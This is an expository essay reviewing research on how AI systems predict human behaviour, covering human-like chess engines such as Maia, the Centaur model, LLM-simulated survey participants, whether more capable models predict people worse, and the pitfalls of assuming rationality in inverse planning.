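A system's prediction score depends only on the situations in the training data. Suppose a customer always buys the cheapest coffee. One modeller thinks she wants to save money, and another thinks she likes the taste. Their predictions agree until a different coffee becomes the cheapest. A system that has learned what people do but not why may also predict wrongly when circumstances change.

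### Predicting human chess moves

Chess is a convenient test because computers play far better than people, and websites have recorded huge numbers of human games along with the players' skill ratings. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often a program chose the same move a person had made, using games from the website Lichess, where the average rating was 1525.

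Stockfish, then the computer world champion, searches through possible continuations for the best move. It matched 33–41% of human moves. Limiting how far ahead it could look did not make it better at predicting weak players, and the version that looked furthest ahead was the best predictor at almost every skill level. Leela, whose neural network learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46%.

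The researchers then built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but learned from human games to predict a person's next move rather than to identify good moves. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band.

| Program | Highest match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (deepest search tested) | 41.1% | 1900 |
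| Leela (strongest version tested) | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Each of the nine Maia networks was most accurate for players at or slightly above the level it had learned from, and less accurate the further a player was from that level. This resembles the advantage people sometimes have in understanding their own group, but here the cause was familiarity rather than structural similarity, because the networks had the same design and differed only in whose games they had learned from. Even the least accurate pairing, the 1900 version predicting players rated 1100, was right 46% of the time, which matched the best engine's highest accuracy.

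Maia also differs from Leela in choosing a move without searching ahead. When the researchers added a small search, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Part of Maia's lead over Leela may therefore come from leaving out the search rather than from training on human games.

Adding search made Maia's procedure more human in one respect, because people look ahead when they play chess, but it made Maia's predictions worse. Maia's success is still compatible with the view that similarity helps prediction. A defender of that view could reply that people don't search as a machine does, and that in fast games they rely largely on intuition, which a network without search may resemble.

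### Newer chess models

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input, and it did at least as well as earlier models at every level. One network can therefore predict both weak and strong players.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with its predecessors on 884,049 positions from fast games. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. The previous best, Allie, matched 55.9%, and GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, matched 53.7%. *Matilda* (2026), a paper about imitating strong players and individuals, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves. No program can get close to 100%, because players of the same strength often choose different moves in the same position.

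Monroe and colleagues also used their network design in Leela, which gained more than 100 rating points and beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The same design can therefore produce superhuman chess or good predictions of ordinary players, depending on which games the network is trained on.

More information about the player's situation also helps. Maia-3 is given the last seven positions as well as the current one. These matter little for finding the best move, but they may reveal what the player is planning. *Otter* (2026) uses both the history of the game and the time on the clock. It matched 55.2% of moves, compared with 47.6% for a version that used only the board. Otter and Maia-3 were tested on different positions, so these figures don't show which program is better.

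### Predicting a blunder without making one

A beginner at chess may leave a piece undefended because they haven't noticed the threat to it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Playing Dumb* whether Maia-2 also fails to detect the threat when it predicts a beginner's move. They selected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a serious mistake at the lowest rating setting but the best move at the highest.

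The researchers then read 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, from the network's internal activity with 96% accuracy. The rating setting made almost no difference to this accuracy. They also retrained only the network's last layer, which turns this activity into a choice of move. At the lowest rating settings, this raised the share of positions in which the network chose the best move from 14% to 83%. Maia-2 therefore contained the information needed for good moves even when it predicted bad ones.

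If beginners blunder because they don't see the threat, Maia-2 predicts their mistakes by a different process. But Jiao and colleagues did not test beginners, and some may know what a threat is but fail to act on one in a fast game. The result does show that a system can predict an error while having the knowledge that would prevent it. This is harder to explain if accurate prediction requires reasoning as the target does.

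### Centaur

Chess has fixed rules and a limited set of moves, but in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behaviour across much of experimental psychology. They wrote out in ordinary language the records of 160 experiments, which covered 60,092 people and over 10 million choices. They then trained Meta's language model Llama to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far, and called the result Centaur.

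The researchers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had held out, and on experiments that were not in the training data. One of these experiments changed the cover story from spaceships to magic carpets but kept the underlying problem the same. Another offered three options, where the most similar training experiment had offered two. The table shows the average of −log *q* for people's actual choices, so lower is better. The figures are comparable only within each row.

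| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's score for predicting new people is equivalent to giving each choice they made a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the psychological models. Centaur scored higher in all but one of the experiments that had a psychological model for comparison.

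The tests on new experiments are encouraging, but the first two were not very far from the training data, which included the spaceship version of the task and problems with more than three options. Logical reasoning was a new domain, but it is less clear that Centaur did well there. The questions came from a law school admission test. If participants chose among five options, as in the real test, giving each option equal probability would have scored log 5, or 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

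Predicting a real person's next choice from their earlier ones is also easier than producing a whole sequence of choices, and a model that does the first well can still fail to generate plausible behaviour (Musslick, 2025). Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur generate whole sequences from its own earlier choices in three experiments. In one, a repeated choice between two sources of reward, Centaur earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored the less familiar option to a similar extent.

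### Does Centaur model people or only fit their answers?

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They also found that its internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting brain activity in people doing one of the tasks. Perhaps learning to predict people makes a system work more like them, but this result is weak evidence of structural similarity, because the match may come from features of the task that both the brain and the model have to track.

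Critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on four tasks after removing the instructions or replacing them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. On two, it did so even when given only the person's previous choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't really understand instructions and relies on statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also attribute much of its advantage to such patterns. They found that Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks when they removed the history of choices.

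The test with the false instruction is less damaging than it looks. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) points out that Centaur is predicting how a story about a participant continues, not taking part in the experiment itself. If the story says that a participant must always press J, but she keeps pressing other keys, a good modeller will expect her to continue. Centaur also predicted better with the original instructions than with any altered version, so it makes some use of them.

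A person's past choices are legitimate evidence of what they will do next. Someone who notices that a friend always orders the same dish has learned something useful about that friend. But a modeller who relies on such patterns will have little evidence when the person faces a new kind of choice, which is when understanding the task matters most.

The more serious criticism is that Centaur lacks human limits. People can remember only a handful of digits after hearing them once, and they need time to respond. According to *Science* (2025), critics complained that Centaur can recall too many digits and respond with superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur behaves in "wildly implausible" ways under simple experimental manipulations because it has none of the basic constraints of human thought. A modeller without those constraints can learn where they usually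 affect behaviour, but it won't be subject to them when the situation changes, whereas a simulator with a human memory would have that memory's limits without having to learn them.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that Centaur's method does not require researchers to design a model themselves. They need only a language model, records of behaviour written in ordinary language and a way to train the model on those records. Because nobody had to specify how people think, Centaur's success is little evidence of how they do. But it supports the view that a machine can predict people by learning from data, even if it is not similar to them.

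According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a method called GeCCo has a language model write short programs that describe how people might be making their choices. These programs predicted people at least as well as Centaur did, and researchers can read them. A system may therefore be able to represent a human process explicitly without working that way itself.

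### Predicting choices from arithmetic

Centaur was trained on millions of human choices, and Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, used neither kind of data. They trained a small language model on a million calculations of the kind needed to work out what a gamble is worth on average. For example, an 80% chance of winning $10 is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8.

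They then fed gambles into the model, recorded its internal activity, and fitted a formula to predict from this activity how often people chose each gamble. On about 13,000 choice problems, the formula accounted for 70.8% of the variation in people's choices. Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of such choices, accounted for 51.5%, and the average value of the gambles alone for 31.6%. A network trained directly on people's choices reached 82.7%.

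The researchers used human choices to fit the formula, so this result does not show that a machine can predict people without any data about them. The formula was far more flexible than prospect theory, since it could draw on hundreds of numbers for each problem. But flexibility alone was not enough, because the same procedure explained only 21% of the variation when the researchers applied it to an untrained model.

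Zhu and colleagues suggest that people depart from rational choice mainly because they miscalculate, and that a model trained on similar calculations learns to represent numbers with similar distortions. If they are right, a shared task can produce some of the similarity that simulation theory requires, even in a system with no brain and no human language. Matching the frequency of numbers in training to real life improved results only slightly, from 69.3% with evenly spread numbers to 70.8%.

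How closely a model's choices resembled people's was again a poor measure of how well it could be used to predict them. When the researchers asked a much larger Llama model to choose between the gambles itself, its choices accounted for only 14% of the variation in people's choices, while a formula fitted to its internal activity accounted for 66%. The model contained information about the gambles that was useful for predicting people but was not apparent from its own choices.

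### Predicting the results of experiments

Social scientists often want to know how a message or situation changes people's answers on average. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*), Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects in total. For each version of an experiment, they instructed GPT-4 to simulate the answers of many different Americans after seeing that version's material. They calculated the predicted effect as the difference between the average simulated answers to two versions.

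*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on nearly the same collection, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as people's forecasts. They remained accurate for unpublished studies, so GPT-4 was not simply reproducing results from its training data.

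A high correlation means that the model generally predicted larger effects where the actual effects were larger. The predicted sizes could still be wrong, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. The experiments were also surveys of Americans, who feature heavily in the text language models learn from. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) concludes that simulated participants can sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable replacements for real ones. Stanford University (2025) reports that simulated participants often give less varied answers than people do, and that the models don't generalise well to new settings.

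### From the average to the individual

Predicting an average effect requires very little knowledge of individuals. Suppose that half the participants in an experiment read a message, and that it raises their support for a policy by 0.2 standard deviations. A modeller who knows the exact effect, and who read the message, can account for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers:

(0.2²/4) / (1 + 0.2²/4) ≈ 0.01.

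The other 99% comes from differences between people that the experiment did not cause. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of human behaviour, therefore has separate tasks for predicting individuals and for predicting the spread of answers in a population.

Researchers have begun to predict individuals using "digital twins", simulations of particular people based on what those people have said or done. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans and had a language model answer a national survey as each of them. The twins matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when retaking the survey two weeks later. That figure is relative to people's own consistency, so it does not mean the twins got 85% of the answers right. A twin can also get many answers right just by giving the ones most common among similar people.

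Chess shows more clearly how much knowing the individual improves prediction. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, built models of single players from only 20 games each. The models matched 53.2% of a player's moves, compared with 51.4% for a model that knew only the player's rating. The older method of retraining Maia on one player's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points, according to *Matilda*, but needed at least 5,000 games. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing how players of that strength behave, and a few of the individual's own games add only a little.

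The method Tang and colleagues used also shows a different role for similarity. They first trained a model on selected players, or "prototypes", who had each played a great many games. For a new player, the system starts from the prototype whose play is most similar and adjusts it to fit the new player's games. This is much like locating a person in Mind-space. The new player's similarity to someone the system has already modelled helps, but the system itself doesn't have to be similar to either player.

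### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) tested whether simulated people give the same reasons as real ones. The researchers showed 94 Indian women descriptions of three sunscreens: a herbal one that was cheaper than the other two, one presented as a dermatologist's, and an expensive Korean one. The women rated how likely they were to buy each product and explained why. The researchers recorded whether each of seven considerations, such as price, safety or trust in the product's claims, had counted for the product, against it or not at all.

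These reasons improved predictions of the women's ratings, even when the statistical model already included information about their backgrounds, their sunscreen use and the products. The researchers then asked language models to simulate the women's responses or predict their reasons directly. The simulated reasons sounded plausible, but they often repeated selling points from the product description instead of identifying what had mattered to each woman.

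This was a small study of one type of product, and the women gave their reasons after their ratings, so some may have been justifications rather than causes. Another limitation is that language models sorted the written explanations into categories. Still, a woman who rejects a sunscreen because of its price may buy it at a discount, while one who doubts that it is safe probably won't. A model that predicts both refusals correctly, but for the wrong reasons, could be wrong about either woman if the seller changes the offer.

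## Do AI systems that reason better than people predict people worse?

Maia and Centaur learned to predict people from records of human choices. Most language models get no such specialised training. Their developers increasingly train them to reach correct answers, and on many problems they now reason better than most people do. If a modeller has to resemble its target, a language model's accuracy in predicting ordinary people should peak when its ability is close to theirs. Accuracy should rise as a weak model improves and starts to detect what they notice, then fall once the model surpasses them and no longer makes their mistakes.

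If AI systems predicted people worse as they reasoned better, that would be an example of inverse scaling, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as larger models performing worse or developing stronger biases. A decline from one model to another may not last. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that many of the known cases turned out to be U-shaped, with performance recovering in still larger models.

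### Why resemblance can fall when prediction doesn't

Most research on this question measures resemblance, the match between a model's own answers and people's. If people make mistakes and a model stops making them, resemblance has to fall at some point. Suppose a test offers two answers to each question. Most people choose correctly on 80% of the questions, but the other 20% contain a trick that most people fall for. Three models of increasing ability might score as follows:

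| Model | Ordinary questions right | Trick questions right | All questions right | Same answer as most people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 20% | 52% | 64% |
| Good | 95% | 30% | 82% | 90% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The good model's answers match people's most closely. The perfect model's answers match less closely because it answers every trick question correctly. But it could still predict people's answers perfectly, as long as it could also identify which questions would fool them. The drop in agreement also depends on how many trick questions the test contains. If only 2% of the questions contained a trick, the perfect model would agree with most people 98% of the time.

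Research on reading has found a peak of this kind. People tend to spend longer on words they didn't expect, so researchers check whether readers slow down on the words that a language model gave a low probability. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes earlier work in which the match was best for models trained on up to about 2 billion words and got steadily worse with further training. One explanation is that the models became too good at predicting rare words that readers don't expect. Because the researchers used the model's own expectations as a stand-in for the reader's, this finding is about resemblance.

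### Predicting choices between gambles

The most direct evidence on prediction comes from models that are now more than two years old. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five language models from 2024 on nearly 10,000 choices between gambles. A problem might offer $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The chance of $10 is worth more on average, but a cautious person may prefer the $5. At least 15 people had answered each problem, so the researchers knew how often people chose each option.

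The researchers gave the models three tasks: to predict what one participant would choose, to predict what share of participants would choose each gamble, and to make the choice themselves. The first two tasks measure how well the models predict people, and the third measures how closely the models' own choices resemble people's, but the results were similar. The table shows results for the first task when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The percentages are calculated from the squared errors that Liu and colleagues report.

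| Model | How often it predicted the gamble worth more on average | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78% | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 0.61 |

The figures for people imply that the majority chose the gamble worth more in only about 74% of the problems. Every model therefore overestimated people's rationality, and the most capable models overestimated it most. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rational choice, but at 0.61 with what people chose.

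This is a clear bias, but as the models' predictions became more rational, their accuracy rose and then levelled off rather than falling. Expecting too much rationality did limited harm because most people usually chose the gamble worth more. A model that always predicts that choice will match the majority in roughly three problems out of four, but can't do better than that.

Whether step-by-step reasoning helped depends on the measure. It raised the correlation with people's choices for all four models tested both with and without it (from 0.48 to 0.61 for GPT-4o), but increased the squared error for three of them. With step-by-step reasoning, each model gave a single all-or-nothing prediction for each problem. If 60% of people choose a gamble, the best guess about any one participant is that they will choose it, but as an estimate of the share, that prediction amounts to 100%, which is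 40 points too high. *Is Capability a Liability?* reports a similar problem in forecasting, where more capable models did better under one scoring rule and worse under another on identical outputs.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. Its predictions for monkeys were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people actually chose. GPT-4o could therefore produce less rational predictions, so its error about people was partly a wrong assumption about how rational they are. A modeller that could only consult its own reasoning would not be able to adjust its predictions for different targets.

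In a second experiment, the models were told which of several sets of objects a person had picked, and had to infer how much that person liked each object. For instance, someone who passes up a bag of three sweets for a single orange one probably likes orange a great deal. Across 47 such choices, GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Earlier research had found that people also interpret each other's choices as if they were rational, even though their own often aren't. The experiment shows that GPT-4o and people make similar inferences, but it doesn't show that either was right about the person choosing. The similarity may help explain why a model that misjudges people can still seem perceptive to them.

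Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up their mistaken view from books and articles, because writers and editors remove many errors of reasoning before publication. If so, the problem comes from the data about people rather than from the models being unlike them.

Evidence on prediction by newer systems is sparse. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025), a later study found that AI systems still overestimate how rational and strategic people are. *CogJev* (2026) includes a planning task in which players could uncover hidden information before deciding. Qwen earned more than any other freely available model, but it predicted people's choices worse than giving every option equal probability would have. It gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 9%, compared with 20% under equal probabilities (an average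 −log *p* of 2.464 against 1.634). The comparison is not quite fair, because people had to pay for each piece of information they uncovered and Qwen, when it played, did not, so uncovering nearly everything was a good strategy only under Qwen's rules.

### Judging unfamiliar games

The clearest sign of a peak comes from Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*. They used 121 board games, most of them new, that vary the rules of tic-tac-toe. In one, the first player places two pieces on the opening move. In another, the first player can win only with a diagonal row. More than 450 people judged the games without playing them, with about 20 people answering each question about each game. Assuming that both players played "reasonably", they estimated the probability *d* of a draw and the probability *w* that the first player would win if there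 was no draw. The researchers combined these into an expected payoff for the first player,

(1 − *d*)(2*w* − 1),

which is 1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss.

The models answered the same questions as people, so this study measures how closely their answers resemble people's. Collins and colleagues compared the models' average estimates with people's and, in the 78 games where they could work it out, with the result of optimal play. They used *R*², the square of the correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match. Against optimal play, OpenAI's models scored 0.38 (GPT-4, reasoning step by step), 0.50 (o1), 0.71 (o3) and 0.82 (GPT-5), while people scored 0.62. The match with people's estimates improved up to o3, which was slightly better than people, and then got worse with GPT-5. One would expect roughly this pattern if surpassing people makes a model less like them.

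For example, GPT-5 and people gave different answers about a version of tic-tac-toe in which the first player starts with two pieces. GPT-5 gave the first player a payoff of 1, which is correct because the first player can always force a win. People gave an average of 0.54, seeing the advantage but not that it guaranteed a win.

Collins and colleagues also compared the models with simpler programs that play the games out. o3's judgements were close to those of a program that imitates beginners by looking only a little way ahead, while GPT-5's were closer to those of a program that searches many possible games. Similar answers are only weak evidence that o3 also worked more like a beginner. In other companies' models whose reasoning the researchers could read, only 15% to 44% of the reasoning about payoffs involved playing out any moves. Comparisons with familiar games were much more common.

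The researchers conclude that GPT-5 has difficulty imitating beginners. Their evidence is an experiment in which they told the models to assume "optimal" rather than "reasonable" play. With that change, o3's estimates came about as close to the optimal result as GPT-5's, which were no closer than before. o3 seems to have distinguished between reasonable and optimal players, while GPT-5 treated them much the same. However, the researchers did not tell GPT-5 to answer as a beginner or ask it what beginners would say, so the experiment shows how GPT-5 interprets "reasonable" but leaves open whether it could predict a beginner's estimate if asked.

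There are other reasons for caution about the peak. The fall appears in only one comparison, between two models from one company. The researchers also varied how much o3 and GPT-5 reasoned, which changed how close the models' estimates were to optimal play but barely affected how well they matched people's estimates. If closeness to optimal play were the only cause of the fall, more reasoning should have reduced the match with people, so some other difference between the two models may have contributed.

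Participants and models also rated how much fun each game would be. The more advanced models' ratings were not consistently closer to people's ratings or further from them. Fun has no optimal answer that could lead a model to differ from people.

### A broader comparison

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared people with 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026 and found no decline. They collected 258 experiments from 100 published papers, on subjects such as cause and effect, moral judgement, other people's beliefs and how physical objects behave. Each model received the same instructions, materials and response options as the human participants. This again measures resemblance, since a model had to say, for example, how much blame someone deserved rather than how much people would assign.

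Larger and newer models matched people's average answers better. Among models released for anyone to run, the correlation between size and how closely they matched people was 0.81 in text-only experiments. After Wu and colleagues controlled for size, the newer of these models matched people no better than the older ones in those experiments. Size therefore seems to have mattered more than developers' other improvements over those two years.

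Even the best models had *R*² values far from the human one. The table compares them with the *R*² between two halves of the human participants, adjusted for the smaller size of each half.

| Type of experiment | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Unreliable data do not explain the gap. The researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original ones with an *R*² of 0.84. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62 on the same experiments.

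Wu and colleagues rejected the idea that the models differed from people because they reasoned better. On the eleven experiments with published accuracy scores, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, which is not a significant difference. The better Gemini did relative to people, the more closely its answers matched theirs, with a correlation of 0.72.

This is good evidence that the remaining gap is not a side effect of superhuman reasoning, at least in these 11 experiments, but much weaker evidence against a peak. The researchers deliberately chose experiments in which people perform close to optimally, so models had little room to surpass them. In the trick-question example, their models were mostly still moving from the first row of the table to the second. Collins and colleagues chose games that beginners often misjudge, so they could observe what happens once models surpass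 people.

Resemblance also improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics, science and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can train models on endless problems in those fields because a computer can check the answers, but it can't check how much blame someone deserves.

### When the right answer and the human answer differ

These results are compatible if better reasoning makes models less like people mainly on questions with a right answer that people often miss. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models from about 2023 and 2024 in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave the models psychology questions that reveal common human biases, and sorted the questions into those about preferences and those about beliefs.

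One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second. Economists' standard theory of rational choice rules out this combination, but people who choose it haven't made a mistake about the facts. Belief questions, such as what will probably happen next, do by contrast have a correct answer.

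More advanced models gave more human-like answers to preference questions but more rational answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten belief questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power helped them answer the belief questions correctly.

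The same pattern appears in tasks where people fall well short of the best strategy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave three such tasks to five language models and 360 people. In one, players repeatedly drew cards from four decks and had to learn which decks paid best in the long run. All five models did better than people and learned differently. In another, players bet on whether a coin was under a red or a blue box, knowing how many boxes there were of each colour. People bet cautiously when the numbers were nearly even and raised their bets as the odds improved, while two of the models bet about 90% whatever the odds. The researchers compared the models' behaviour with people's but did not ask the models to predict how people would bet.

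On questions with no correct answer, models do not consistently become less like people as they become more capable. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between a standard and a more expensive version of products such as jam. The description suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. Every model chose the expensive version more often when the purchase sounded like a treat, as people do. According to the theory of human choice that the paper tests, people do this because they care more about quality and less about price when buying a treat. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both the greater weight on quality and the lower weight on price.

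More capable models were not consistently less sensitive to such descriptions, although they should be if the descriptions sway people because their attention is limited. The largest model in one family was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, while in another family the larger models were less sensitive. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect either. This study, too, measures how closely models resemble people, and it does so indirectly, because Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and earlier human studies rather than with people answering the same questions. A mismatch with the theory could mean that the theory describes people badly.

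Whether a question has a right answer does not fully explain these results. Choosing between two gambles is partly a matter of preference, so by that explanation the models that Liu and colleagues tested should have become more human-like as they improved. Instead, both their own choices and their predictions of people's choices became more rational. One possible reason is that the questions Bini and colleagues used are famous, and the typical human answers appear in many textbooks. Liu and colleagues used thousands of obscure gambles with explicit probabilities, so the models may have calculated the answers instead.

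### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Role-play falls between resemblance and prediction, because the model gives its own answer but is told to answer as a particular kind of person would. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 12 models play participants of various ages, incomes and education levels in 15 earlier studies of online privacy and security. They scored the results from 0 to 100 on 30 tests.

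The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64, and the more capable models were often no better. GPT-4.1 came last with 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61. GPT-5 scored 59 with moderate reasoning and 60 with very little. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be worse at imitating people's hasty and inconsistent decisions about privacy.

The scores are only a rough guide, however. For the 11 tests of behaviour, the researchers divided the rate of some behaviour in one condition by the rate in another, and gave more points for larger ratios. Suppose people disclose secrets 1.4 times as often on a casual website as on a formal one. A simulation that reproduced this ratio exactly would score only 54, while one that exaggerated it to 14 would score 79. A low score on these tests therefore doesn't always mean a poor simulation, and a difference of a few points between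 models means little.

Li and colleagues also instructed four of the models to weigh convenience, effort, trust and risk as people do in everyday life, rather than look for the best possible decision. This raised average scores by 2 to 3 points. Predictions of what people do improved, but predictions of what people say about themselves got slightly worse on average. For example, one simulated participant who had declared himself extremely motivated to protect his accounts gave a more moderate answer after the instruction, although real people tend to give idealistic ones. A general instruction to be less rational evidently doesn't capture when people are less rational.

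Other results suggest that a model can predict people's mistakes without being prone to them. Maia-2, for example, predicted beginners' blunders that it had the information to avoid. GPT-4o's predictions about monkeys likewise show that a model can give answers other than its usual one.

None of these studies tests the predicted peak properly. To do that, researchers would need a series of models ranging from worse than people to much better, and problems that people often get wrong. They would ask each model separately to solve a problem and to say how most people would answer it. With the board games, for instance, o3, GPT-5 and their successors could estimate both the true payoff and the payoff that beginners would expect. As the first estimate gets better, the second should get worse if accurate prediction depends on likeness, but improve if models can learn about human error as they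 learn about anything else.

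## What goes wrong when a system assumes that others reason as it does?

A system that expects people to be more rational than they are will mispredict some of their choices, as several language models did with gambles. It may also misread what people want, because inferring a goal from an action requires an assumption about how goals lead to actions. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred goal may be wrong too.

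### Reasoning back from actions to goals

Inverse planning makes the assumption explicit. The modeller starts with a theory of how goals and beliefs produce actions, then reasons backwards from the actions it sees. *AutoToM* (2025), which describes a system that builds such theories automatically, traces the method to work by Chris Baker and colleagues in 2009 and 2017, and notes that it treats the target as rational. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the full mathematics. In outline, there are three steps:

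1. The modeller lists the goals and beliefs the target might have and how likely each is.
2. For each combination, the modeller works out a plan, and from this how likely each action would be.
3. The modeller compares these predictions with what the target did, and raises the probability of the goals that made those actions likely.

A modeller that uses its own planning process in the second step is simulating the target, so the two need to plan alike. But a programmer can instead give the modeller any planning process, including one that makes human mistakes.

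The usual choice is a noisy version of rationality. If *U*(*a*) is how much the target values the result of action *a*, the probability of choosing it is

*P*(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*a′*)),

where the sum runs over all available actions. The number β measures how reliably the target picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the target almost always picks the best. With two options whose values differ by Δ, the better one has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

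The assumed β determines how confident a modeller becomes about someone's goal after seeing a single action. Suppose a visitor reaches a junction with a café to the left and a library to the right, and turning away from their goal is worth 2 units less than turning towards it. If β is 1, 88% of visitors turn towards their goal. A modeller who knows this and thought both goals equally likely should be 88% sure that someone who turns left wants the café. A modeller who assumes β = 5 will be more than 99.99% sure, but will be wrong about roughly one visitor in eight.

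Researchers often fix β in advance. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), for example, sets it at 0.5 for all four experiments without fitting it to human behaviour.

### A wrong assumption that fits the data

A wrong β can go unnoticed because it may fit everything the modeller has seen. A person with β = 1 who values one option 1 unit more than another picks the better option 73% of the time. A modeller that assumes β = 5 thinks she chooses more reliably than she does, so it concludes from how often she picks the other option that she barely prefers the better one. It infers a difference of 0.2 units and, because 5 × 0.2 = 1 × 1, it correctly predicts that she picks the better option 73% of the time.

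If more time to think raises her β to 3, she picks the better option 95% of the time, but the modeller still predicts 73%.

The formula contains only the product of β and the difference in value, so the modeller can't work out either number from choices in one setting. Someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly behaves like someone who cares little but chooses carefully. In the second setting the product rises from 1 to 3, but the modeller can't tell whether she is thinking better or has come to care more. If it knows that her preferences have stayed the same, it can work out that her β has tripled. It could then predict her choices correctly even if it started from a wrong estimate, since 15 × 0.2 is also 3.

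The error matters more when a system compares people. Suppose Ann has a β of 1 and Ben has a β of 5, and both value a treatment 1 unit more than the alternative. A system that assumes β = 5 for everyone will estimate that Ben wants the treatment five times as much as Ann does. If only one treatment is available, Ben will get it because he fills in forms more carefully, even though Ann values it equally.

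### Bias that looks like preference

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices, but systematic ones don't. For example, a student might value a film at 4 units and an evening of revision at 6, but the benefit of revision arrives next week, and he halves the value of anything he can't have now. Tonight the film is worth 4 to him and revision only 3. If his β is 1, he watches the film on 73% of evenings.

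A modeller that assumes he is patient will infer that he values the film 1 unit more than revision, when he actually values it 2 units less. Watching him for longer only makes the modeller more certain of this. Its predictions will also fail when he plans for next month. Both options are then in the future, so the film counts for 2 and revision for 3, and he will usually choose revision. A system that tries to help him by acting on this inference might clear his diary for films.

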